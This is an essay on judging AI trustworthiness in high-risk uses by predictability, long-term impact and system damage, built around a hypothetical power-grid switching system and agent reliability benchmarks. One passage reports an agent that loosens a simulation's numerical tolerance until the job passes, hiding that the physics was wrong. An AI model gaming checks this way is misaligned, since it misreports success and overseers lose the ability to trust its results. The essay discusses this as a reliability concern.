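# Predictability, long-term impact and system damage as criteria for trusting AI in high-risk and mission-critical uses

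## High-risk and mission-critical uses, and what it is to trust a technology in them

To trust a technology is to be willing to depend on it when its success is not certain and its failure would cause harm. A chief engineer, hospital board or commander may have to decide whether an AI system should be allowed to act, or to steer the people who act, in a place where mistakes are dangerous, such as a power grid, hospital, aircraft or military command. They can also choose to let the system only propose actions, which a human must approve. The decision depends largely on the system's predictability, its long-term impact, and the damage its failure could do to the larger system around it.

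### Uses in which failure is costly

A high-risk use is one in which failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, though some laws define the term by a list of uses instead. Engineers have an older term, safety-critical, for a use in which failure can kill or injure people or do serious physical damage to property or the environment. A mission-critical use is one in which failure stops an organisation from doing what it exists to do, whether or not anyone is harmed.

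A use of technology can be high-risk, safety-critical or mission-critical without being the other two, though people often use the words interchangeably, perhaps because some uses, such as air traffic control, are all three. A bank's system for screening loan applicants is high-risk because it can deny people credit because of their ethnicity, but nobody is physically injured and the bank goes on lending. A crewless submarine surveying an empty stretch of seabed is safety-critical in the engineers' sense because it can destroy itself and pollute the water, but it threatens no one's health or rights, and an operator with a second submarine can finish the survey. The monthly payroll run at a company that pays other firms' staff is mission-critical. If it fails, the company cannot provide the one service its clients pay for, and the clients' staff get their wages two days late.

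The difference between high-risk and mission-critical uses affects what a buyer should ask for. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields from telecoms to defence for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One of them, a software architect for driver-assistance systems, works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous driving. A payroll company needs to know how quickly it can restart a failed run, and has no use for a failure rate like that.

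### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions, such as a live cable lying across a road. Risk also includes how likely the loss is and how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference with an ocean, using "hazard" more loosely for any source of danger. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. Adding safeguards can make a risk as small as desired, but never zero.

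To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer gives one row of a table, a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability and consequence" because they thought the common phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading. Suppose grid software often restores power to a street slowly, and once in many years sends current into a line that a repair crew is holding. Multiplication can give the two scenarios the same score, though no one would call them the same risk. Averaging over many scenarios also loses too much information. Kaplan and Garrick therefore sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the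 worst one down, which yields a curve showing the chance of each level of damage or worse. Risk analysts still compute both the probabilities and the consequences of failure scenarios, as in Paté-Cornell's paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution.

They also point out that risk depends on what the observer knows, which matters a good deal for AI. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. In much the same way, a vendor who knows that its tests included few storms would see more risk in a system than a buyer who does not.

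Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power, objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no analysis should be believed. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is infinite, but proposed adding a category for every scenario not yet thought of and estimating its probability from the evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that no such scenario has happened so far, which is some evidence about a machine with decades of service but very little about a newly trained model. They also noted that the objection applies to every option, including not building the reactor. It applies to rejecting an AI system too, since the people or machines that do the work instead can also fail in ways nobody has listed.

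### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People say they trust both their doctor and their brakes, but in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) the philosopher Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Someone who trusted can feel betrayed when things go wrong, whereas someone who only relied can only be disappointed. By that standard, people trust a surgeon but seem only to rely on an AI system, as they rely on a train.

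In *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) report the objection that "trust" is the wrong word for present AI systems because they have no intentions or moral agency. Balis and O'Neill keep the word but use it to mean expectations about how an AI system will behave, with no assumption about its motives.

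DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a human operator who misuses authority may lose a career over it, and knows this before acting. An AI system has no career to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. If trust in the system is betrayed, therefore, the organisation that deployed it seems responsible for the betrayal. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who build AI systems and seven affected by AI-assisted decisions. One research manager took a similar view, telling them that trustworthiness was less a question about the AI than about the organisation that makes it.

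Psychologists who study automation divide trust from reliance differently. In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review from 2004, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour of using that agent. Trust can lead to a willingness to depend on the agent, and then to reliance, but circumstances can prevent either step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off for lack of time to engage it. People may also rely on a system without trusting it. One company head told Vereschak and colleagues that users may follow a recommendation because they have no other solution. The number of staff who use a system is therefore weak evidence that they trust it.

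Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system and its setting that make trust warranted, whether or not anyone trusts the system. Lee and See describe what happens when trust does not match capability. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits. Raising trust is a sensible aim in the mills, but it would have been dangerous on the ship.

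Trusting an AI system also requires looking beyond the model itself. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents, systems that plan and take actions in several steps, in power grids and other engineering fields. They argue that agents must be judged against the demands of the particular field, including timing, resilience and the consequences of a wrong action. DeBardeleben gives an example from scientific computing, in which an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation can loosen a numerical tolerance until the job finishes. This meets the agent's measure of success but hides the evidence that the physics was wrong. DeBardeleben therefore would not call a system trustworthy merely because its answers in evaluation are usually acceptable.

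### Why predictability comes first, at least in theory

Predictability has been important in this literature since 1985, when the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust in close relationships grows in stages. In Lee and See's summary, trust is based at first on predictability, the degree to which one person can anticipate what the other will do. Later it is based on dependability, a judgement of character more than of particular acts, and finally on faith.

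Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, traces how Muir applied this scheme to machines in papers of 1987 and 1994. For Muir, a machine is predictable when it acts consistently in a given situation. It is dependable when operators can count on it as a whole, and they have faith in it when they expect it to cope with situations its past behaviour gives no evidence about. Lee and See later regrouped these ideas under three headings: performance (what the automation does), which includes predictability and reliability, process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), building trust begins with forming a mental model accurate enough for the operator to predict the system.

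Experiments have not supported the proposed order. In 1996 Muir and Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rate their overall trust and its proposed components after each session. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of what Muir had expected. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant in software and repeated the study with twelve male students, then with engineering students. A further experiment tested drivers in a simulator of a partly automated car. In general, dependability was the best predictor of trust from the first encounter onwards.

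These small studies of novices cannot settle how trust grows over years in a control room, but they do not support the idea that people wait for proof of predictability before they trust a machine. If anything, this strengthens the case for testing predictability explicitly, because the operators' confidence may have formed for other reasons.

Predictability is also a puzzling criterion for trust, because trust requires uncertainty, which predictability removes. Lee and See include uncertainty in their definition of trust, and Balis and O'Neill hold that there can be no trust without risk. Someone who knew in advance every decision a system would make, and all the consequences, would have no need to trust it, so perfect predictability is an odd goal to pursue for the sake of trust.

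The usual answer is that trust concerns whatever remains uncertain, and in real use something always does. Testing reduces this uncertainty, and safeguards limit the harm that can result from it. DeBardeleben similarly defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. Several of the people whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed said that trust comes into play when a task is too complex for a person to check the quality of the AI system's recommendation. A system's error rate can also be predictable even when its individual results are not. A hospital might know very accurately that a system misreads one scan in fifty but have no idea which one, and each patient is affected by the result for their own scan.

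### What practitioners mean by "trustworthy"

People who build and run such systems also treat predictability as a major part of trustworthiness. The practitioners in the study by Bosch and colleagues largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and does nothing else. A telecoms architect defined trustworthiness as delivering what is expected, "nothing more, nothing less". An architect of defence surveillance systems wanted a small change in the input to produce a small change in the output, and added that the system must not be "talking to some secret server somewhere".

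Generative AI fits this definition badly because the same request can produce different outputs. A development lead in airline crew planning described the problem as "8 out of 10 correct", meaning that most outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong without a reliable check. Another practitioner, who modernises old business software, said "I don't trust AI at all" and relied instead on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates.

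They differed over how to establish trust, and Bosch and colleagues sort their answers into four approaches. Operational trust comes from measuring outcomes in use. It suits the crew planner, whose customers have for decades acted on optimisation software they cannot see into, and it works best where feedback arrives within seconds. Engineering trust comes from staged tests. A consultant on underwater vehicles recalled that engineers once extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests, and the $5 million machine veered off after its third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. Under statistical trust, success means staying within an agreed margin of error. Containment-based trust treats the model as unreliable and depends on the architecture around it.

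Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the study is good evidence of what experienced people mean by trust, but it does not measure how often AI systems meet that standard. It also exposes a problem with operational trust, which is learned by experience and works poorly when failures are silent or when one bad output is catastrophic. Those failures matter most in high-risk uses.

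### Three criteria that can fail separately

"Nothing more, nothing less" describes how a system performs its task. It does not cover how the system affects the people and institutions around it over ten years, or how far the damage spreads when it fails. The three criteria divide these concerns as follows.

- Predictability: can someone anticipate how well the system will perform, and when it will not?
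- Long-term impact: can anyone foresee the effects that appear only after people, institutions and data have adapted to the system?
- System damage: could a failure take away functions of the wider system, meaning the machines, people and organisations that the AI system is part of and does not control?

A system can fail any one of these criteria and pass the rest. For example, suppose a hospital uses an AI system once, for a month, to clear a backlog of scans. The system fails on predictability if nobody can tell which scans it is likely to get wrong. It passes on long-term impact because a month is too short for anyone to adapt to it, and on system damage because each mistake affects only one patient.

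A benefits office might have the opposite problem, a system that fails only on long-term impact. The system applies the rules correctly to the claims that come in, its limits are well known, and clerks can take over if it stops. But over the years, claimants and their advisers will learn to write claims to suit it and the office will hire different people, and no one can predict what the claims or the staff will eventually be like.

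An automatic controller on the only power line into a region illustrates system damage. Engineers know its failure rate and the conditions that cause failure, and it has not surprised them in thirty years of use. When it fails, the region loses power, and its water pumps and telephone masts stop working too.

### An electricity network as a running example

A hypothetical case shows how the criteria apply together. A utility supplies electricity to 1 million customers. Its control-room dispatchers make 20,000 decisions a year about which switches to open or close to isolate a fault, route power around it, or make a line safe for a repair crew. Of these, 18,000 are routine and 2,000 are made during storms, when several faults occur at once and information is poor. A vendor offers an AI system that would make the decisions and operate the switches itself. In tests, its decisions were acceptable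 99.5% of the time.

| | Decisions a year | Bad decisions by dispatchers | Bad decisions by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18,000 | 90 (0.5%) | no separate figure |
| Storm | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | no separate figure |
| Total | 20,000 | 130 (0.65%) | about 100 (0.5%) |

On these figures, the AI system would make about 30 fewer bad decisions a year than the people it replaces, a reduction of almost a quarter. Because the utility's use is high-risk, safety-critical and mission-critical, that reduction is a serious argument for approving the system.

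But the totals don't account for the consequences of each decision. Many bad switching decisions only prolong an outage, while a few could electrocute a repair worker or overload a line that thousands of other customers depend on. Kaplan and Garrick's table would list these as separate scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence, and the vendor's 99.5% figure provides neither for any of them.

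The figure is also an average over all conditions. If the AI system errs equally often everywhere, it will make about 90 bad routine decisions, the same as the dispatchers, and only 10 bad decisions in storms, compared with their 40. If all 100 errors fall in storms, it will be wrong in 5% of storm decisions, two and a half times as often as the dispatchers, when the network is least able to tolerate errors. Both possibilities are consistent with the test result.

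## What it means for an AI system to be predictable

An AI system is predictable to the extent that someone can work out beforehand which of its decisions will be bad. For example, a power utility may know from the vendor's tests roughly how often a system will make a bad switching decision, but not which decisions those will be.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (first posted in 2023, published in a journal in 2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues instead ask how well one can anticipate whether the result will be good. They use "validity" for a measured outcome that someone wants to predict, such as the correctness or safety of the result.

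Validity is usually easier to predict than behaviour. Nobody can foresee every turn and braking point of a self-driving car, because these depend on what other drivers and pedestrians do. But a passenger only needs to know whether the car will arrive safely. Similarly, a grid dispatcher may not mind which of several safe routes an AI system chooses for power.

Zhou and colleagues treat predicting validity as a problem separate from the system's own task. A separate model, called an assessor, can learn to make this prediction from past cases labelled as successes or failures. It then estimates the system's chance of success on the next case, which it can do before the system produces any output.

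### The formal definition

The definition measures unpredictability, written Q. This is the lowest expected prediction error that any predictor in a given family can reach, within a budget and over a time horizon. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), puts it in a formula equivalent to this one:

Q(p, 𝓗ₜ, F(b)) = min E[ S( p̂(Vₜ₊ₕ | Hₜ), v ) ], with the minimum over all p̂ in F(b)

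- V is validity, and v is the value it turns out to have, for example 1 for a good switching decision and 0 for a bad one.
- Hₜ is the history up to time t, meaning the cases, AI systems and users up to and including the present ones, with all earlier outputs and results. 𝓗ₜ is the distribution from which such histories come.
- h is the horizon, or how far ahead the prediction reaches. It is zero for the decision at hand and large for a question about next winter.
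- p is the true probability of each value of V, given the history, and p̂ is a predictor's estimate of it.
- F(b) is the family of predictors that someone could build with a budget b of data, computing power, time or other resources.
- S is a penalty for the gap between forecast and result.
- E is the average over histories and results, and "min" selects the predictor with the lowest average penalty.

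A common choice for S is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of heads on every throw has an expected squared error of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Forecasting 50% every time would give an average penalty of 0.25, and forecasting heads with certainty would give 0.30. The honest forecast has the lowest penalty, 0.21, which is why Zhou and colleagues require a score of this type. Even an honest forecaster cannot do better without information about the individual throw. Statisticians call such irreducible randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty epistemic when more information or a better model could remove it.

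For a single decision by a system with no memory, the formula doesn't include the history, and the predictor needs only the case, the system and the user. For the utility, these are a particular fault on the network, the vendor's AI system and the control room that uses it.

### Who is predicting, and with what information

Because Q depends on F(b), a system has no single level of predictability. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average validity of 62.5%. The cars differ in how their success relates to two features of a journey, the bends in the road and the fog. One car's success depends on the bends and another's on the fog, so a simple curve based on one feature predicts each well. The success of two more cars depends on both features, so a predictor needs both to do well. No simple function of bends and fog predicts success for the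 last two cars, and there may be no pattern to find.

If each journey either succeeded or failed, a passenger who knew only the average success rate would have an expected squared error of about 0.23 with any of these cars. A weather report would greatly improve the passenger's predictions for the fog-dependent car but barely improve them for the last two.

People also vary in how well they use the information they have. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which Dreyfuss and Raux asked ordinary people to forecast whether an AI system would succeed. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time, while a calibrated predictor would have scored 0.15. They judged the AI as they might judge a person, distrusting it after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusting it too much after one success on a hard question.

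A person's feeling that they can predict a system is weak evidence that they can. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) treats this feeling as a separate quantity that researchers can measure with a questionnaire. A dispatcher might score high on the questionnaire and still be unable to predict which of the system's decisions will be bad.

A record of an AI system's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do, especially if conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an AI system weakly predictable in changed conditions if an observer can prove that it will not take at least some of the available decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI is not even weakly predictable, because its past behaviour is consistent with several internal models of the world and the best decision depends on which model it has.

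Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) proved in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a reliable model and a compromised one can match in accuracy, calibration and coverage (how often a model's stated range contains the true answer), yet behave very differently once deployed. An engineer who can inspect how a system reaches its decisions may therefore foresee failures that a buyer with only the test results cannot. When a vendor calls a system predictable, the buyer should ask who can predict its behavior and what information they need to do so.

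### Properties that are easy to confuse with predictability

Predictability differs most clearly from accuracy. Zhou and colleagues imagine a classifier that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. If it always chooses the right department, or always chooses a wrong one, anyone can predict whether it will succeed. Q is zero in both cases, although accuracy is 100% in the first and 0% in the second.

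A deterministic system always produces the same output for the same input, but it can still be hard to predict whether that output will be valid. For example, a classifier that sends every complaint to the same department is simple and deterministic, but predicting its errors requires working out where each complaint belongs, which is the task the classifier was meant to do. If validity involves no randomness, some computable function can in principle predict it perfectly, but people may be unable to find that function in practice. A system can also behave randomly and have predictable validity. If it chooses randomly between two equally safe routes for power, its behaviour is uncertain but the result is always acceptable.

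*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), illustrates consistency with the example of an anti-personnel landmine. A mine may be very consistent, exploding every time something above a certain weight presses on it, but the people who lay it do not know who will step on it, or when.

Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and its actual success rate. A system that is right 99.5% of the time and reports 99.5% confidence in every decision is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find the errors. If a poorly calibrated system reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong, anyone who notices the pattern can predict every failure.

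A robust system keeps working when conditions change. A delivery drone that always succeeds in dry weather and always crashes in rain is not robust, but its owner can predict from the forecast whether a flight will succeed and use the drone on dry days.

Explainability mostly concerns what people can say about a decision after the system has made it. Engineers may find out exactly why a delivery robot failed to deliver a parcel, even though none of them could have foreseen the failure. Conversely, a passenger who doesn't know how a car's software works may learn that the car copes badly with fog.

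### Technical and operational predictability

In military systems, people sometimes cannot predict whether a result will be good without predicting what the system will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if the people using it can anticipate its individual actions.

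The ICRC makes a similar distinction between knowing the process by which a weapon functions and knowing the outcome of using it. One example is a loitering weapon, which waits in the air until it detects a certain type of radar and then attacks it. Even if the weapon detects and attacks that type of radar every time, as it did in tests, its user does not know which radar it will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby. A commander who cannot foresee these consequences will struggle to comply with the laws of war, so for this weapon, validity includes the place and time of the attack.

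For a public discussion, UNIDIR asked how much unpredictability is inherent in any complex autonomous weapon in real use. The ICRC answers that some always remains, because events in the environment trigger such weapons at a time and place their users do not know.

The same applies to the electricity network, to a lesser degree. The utility's managers may be satisfied if the 99.5% figure holds in use, but a repair crew beside a line wants to know whether the system is about to switch that line on.

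Limits on where and how a system operates can make its effects more predictable. The ICRC suggests restricting a system's task, environment and area of operation, and how long it acts alone. An aircraft's autopilot is easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because airspace is simpler than a street.

### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system is predicted to work well enough, and outside which it should not act. Zhou and colleagues call it a validity envelope and formally define it as the largest part of the distribution of cases for which expected validity is at least some level ω and the predictor's expected error is at most some level σ.

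Suppose the utility can choose between two systems that both match the vendor's accuracy figure of 99.5%. System A is right in 99.9% of routine decisions and 95.9% of storm decisions. System B's errors follow no detectable pattern, so the best estimate of the chance that any one of its decisions is right is 99.5%, in any weather. The utility can let either system make every decision, or give the 2,000 storm decisions to its dispatchers, who get 40 wrong.

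| Expected bad decisions a year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine decisions by the system | 18 | 90 |
| Storm decisions by the system | 82 | 10 |
| Total if the system decides everything | 100 | 100 |
| Storm decisions by dispatchers | 40 | 40 |
| Total if dispatchers take the storms | 58 | 130 |

If the utility requires 99.9% validity, A's envelope is the 18,000 routine decisions. B has no envelope at that standard, because nobody can name a set of conditions under which it is right 99.9% of the time.

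If dispatchers handle the storms, they make 40 bad decisions a year in them, while A makes 18 in routine work and B makes 90. The total with A falls from 100 to 58. With B it rises from 100 to 130, because B would have got only 10 storm decisions wrong. Dispatchers working without any AI system also make 130 bad decisions a year, 90 of them routine, so using B this way is no better than not buying it. People should therefore take over during storms if the system is A but not if it is B, even though both systems have the same average.

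Comparing the systems by Q alone would hide most of this difference. The expected squared error of a forecaster who knows the weather is 0.00483 with A and 0.00498 with B, while that of a forecaster who does not is 0.00498 with both. When failures are this rare, a tiny difference in average forecasting error can correspond to 42 fewer bad decisions a year.

The calculation assumes that the utility knows these rates, which would take a lot of testing to establish. It also assumes that someone can recognise a storm in time to hand over to the dispatchers, and that the dispatchers stay as good at dealing with storms when they no longer handle routine faults.

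A system that is less reliable than its rivals on average can be the better purchase if it is more reliable in the environment where it will be used. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* makes this point about military equipment, noting that many specialised weapons exist for this reason.

### Why predictable systems still surprise people

Some surprising events had a known chance of happening. The utility expects System A to make 18 bad routine decisions a year, so when one occurs, it does not necessarily mean that anyone misjudged anything. If the remaining errors are as random as the coin toss, better forecasting cannot remove them. The utility can still limit the harm, for example by having crews earth a line before they touch it.

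Other surprises occur because people misjudged a condition they knew about. The utility might install a new type of switch and find that A's 99.9% figure, measured on the old switches, no longer holds. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) attributes many such failures in autonomous military systems to data problems and describes them as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". An organisation can be sure that gaps in its data will cause some failures without knowing which ones. More testing and monitoring can reduce this uncertainty, unlike the uncertainty about the coin.

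The most difficult surprises are outcomes nobody had listed. Taddeo and colleagues argue that even an AI system designed and developed without errors can produce formally correct but unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen at deployment. For instance, the switching system might follow every rule but operate one circuit breaker so often that it wears out. If the tests counted each of those decisions as acceptable, an assessor would have predicted success every time and, by that standard, been right. A better assessor would not help, because the measure of validity does not include wear on the breaker.

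Kaplan and Garrick add a category for scenarios no one has thought of yet to their risk estimates, but an operating envelope has no equivalent. Its boundary depends on what the designers decided to measure.

### Whether predictability should come before performance

Zhou and colleagues argue that the design, selection and use of AI should give predictability priority over performance. Their argument has roughly these steps:

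1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose AI system will be valid for every input, partly because no complete specification exists to check it against.
2. A high average does not tell users which cases will fail.
3. If people can anticipate a failure, they can avoid it or limit the harm.
4. Trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on anticipating failures.
5. Therefore, predictability should come before performance.

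The first two steps are hard to dispute for general-purpose systems, and systems A and B illustrate the second. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) supports the third, arguing that organisations can manage predictable failures by designing guardrails, oversight and handovers around them. But a handover reduces errors only if the people taking over make fewer of them than the system. If the dispatchers got 5% of storm decisions wrong instead of 2%, handing them A's storm decisions would raise the number of bad ones from 82 to 100.

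The fourth step is stronger for some of the five aims than for others. Legal liability often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. Control also depends on prediction, since being able to take the wheel is little use if the driver isn't warned early enough that the car will need help. The case for alignment, making a system do what its users want, is weaker, because even a perfect prediction that a system will serve someone badly does not make it serve them better. Zhou and colleagues imagine a passenger who asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner, and a car that takes a gentler road because winding ones have made this passenger sick before. Predicting whether the passenger will be pleased requires information about the passenger as well as the car.

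The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which show that predictability is valuable, perhaps indispensable, but not that it outweighs any gain in performance. When dispatchers handle the storms, System A leads to 58 bad decisions out of 20,000. A system whose errors were as scattered as B's would do better if its average accuracy exceeded 99.71%. It would be less predictable in the sense that matters for a handover, but the utility should probably still prefer it unless its rare errors were more dangerous than A's.

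Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a tension between validity and predictability, since a model that always fails is fully predictable. They recommend balancing the two. They also make a more cautious claim, which is much easier to defend, that the more predictable system is preferable when all else is equal.

**Predictable harm.** A system that is always wrong is easy to rule out, because the envelope requires a minimum level of validity that it never reaches. A system that predictably harms someone other than its owner is a more serious problem. A bank may be able to forecast exactly which applicants its loan software will reject unfairly, and keep using it because the approved loans are profitable. The bank's forecasts don't protect applicants who never see them. Zhou and colleagues allow a predictor to include fairness among the outcomes it forecasts, but someone has to choose to include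 it.

Predictability can also help an enemy. If AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a military problem, Brookings (2020), an American research institute, expects a savvy adversary to "attempt to change the problem". Part of the solution is that predictability depends on who is predicting. A guard who patrols at random times is hard for a burglar to predict, but the guard's employer can still predict that the building will be safe. Ideally, a system's operators could predict its validity without its enemies being able to predict its behaviour.

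An attacker who learned that System A hands over to the dispatchers in storms could still fake storm readings to overload them with work. An intelligent attacker also looks for cases unlike those in the operators' records, so forecasts based on those records are likely to be least reliable during an attack.

**Novelty.** People often want AI to produce something they could not have thought of themselves. One participant in *Perceived System Predictability* said of a system that is too predictable, "I wonder what the point of having it is". Zhou and colleagues reply that a user can predict whether an output will be valid without predicting the output itself. Their example is a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants original, even surprising, wording, but it needs to predict whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offending anyone and persuade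 people to buy the product.

The reply is most convincing when people can tell good results from bad ones without knowing in advance what form the results will take. It is less convincing for an entirely new way of rerouting power, because the engineers may have to study the plan before they can tell whether it is safe. Zhou and colleagues allow for predictors that examine an output before anyone acts on it, and say that this is easier than predicting beforehand, especially for safety. But examining the output takes time, and the dispatchers may not have enough during a storm.

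## How predictable AI systems are when measured

To measure how predictable an AI system is, researchers run it on tasks with known answers and compare the results with a forecast. The forecast can be the system's own stated confidence or a separate assessor's estimate of its chance of success. Recent models estimate their overall success rate noticeably better than 2024 models did. But neither the models nor the assessors can reliably predict which tasks the system will fail, especially when the work is unfamiliar.

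### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model as an agent with tools on two sets of tasks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, each with one short correct answer. The other set, τ-bench, simulates an airline's service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

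Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times under identical conditions. They then varied the conditions by rewording the instructions with the typos and abbreviations of real users, making some of the agent's tool calls fail, and changing the names and formats of the data it received. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its answer was right.

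They turned the results into twelve scores, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. "Predictability" is narrower here than in the formal definition of Q, because the only predictor is the agent itself, which gives its forecast after doing the work. The consistency scores also matter for predicting a system's behavior, since a dispatcher who has watched it isolate a fault correctly will expect it to do the same next time.

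### How the scores work

Suppose the utility picks four difficult faults from past storms and has its AI system solve each one five times in a simulator. The system gets two of them right every time, one right three times out of five, and one wrong every time. Outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The four faults score 1, 1, 0.04 and 1, so the system's outcome consistency is 0.76. The fault it always gets wrong counts as fully consistent, because the score measures whether an outcome repeats and ignores whether it is good. With five runs, a single odd one out lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36.

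The predictability scores compare confidence with results. Suppose the system now handles ten more difficult faults, once each, and gets eight right. The vendor can have it give either a flat report, with 80% confidence every time, or a graded report, with 70% confidence for each of the eight right decisions and 60% for each of the two wrong ones.

- Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|. The N decisions go into bins by stated confidence. In bin b there are n_b decisions, of which a share ȳ_b were right, and their average confidence was c̄_b. Princeton University's *Methodology* page specifies ten bins of equal width.
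- Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong decision in which the right one had the higher confidence. Ties count half. Statisticians call this figure the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.
- Brier = 1 − (1/N) Σ (c − y)², where c is the confidence in a decision and y is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Subtracting from 1 makes a high score good, whereas in the usual form of the Brier score a low one is.

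| | Flat report | Graded report |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Only the graded report helps a dispatcher decide when to take over. Taking over whenever the reported confidence fell below 65% would catch both bad decisions. Yet the two reports have almost the same Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues summarize predictability with the Brier score alone, so a buyer who wants to know when to take over should also ask for the discrimination score.

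### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in reliability

Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although the newest models in general were clearly more accurate.

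Part of this gap probably comes from how the team calculates the average. Most agents score close to 1 for coping with technical faults, and an agent that failed at everything would get the top score for outcome consistency, so the average has little room to rise. On the dashboard, the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, so the separate reliability scores are more informative than the average.

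Calibration has improved most clearly. Scores range from 0.36 for the worst agent on the dashboard to 0.93 for the best. Earlier models often gave wrong answers with high stated confidence, but the stated confidence of recent Claude models is much closer to their actual success rate. On τ-bench, however, Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every agent, with only modest improvement in the newer Claude models.

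Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse than older ones. Scores across both benchmarks range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The most accurate agent, which got 80% of its tasks right, scored 0.54. On τ-bench, an airline that accepted only the answers in which an agent was most confident would have done almost no better than one that accepted answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the only exceptions, and their advantage was modest.

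Rewording an instruction reduced agents' accuracy more than technical problems did. After rewording, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, averaged over the two benchmarks. In a control room, one dispatcher may type "isolate feeder 12" and another "take F12 out pls". A system that treats these as different requests is hard to predict, even when the network is in the same state.

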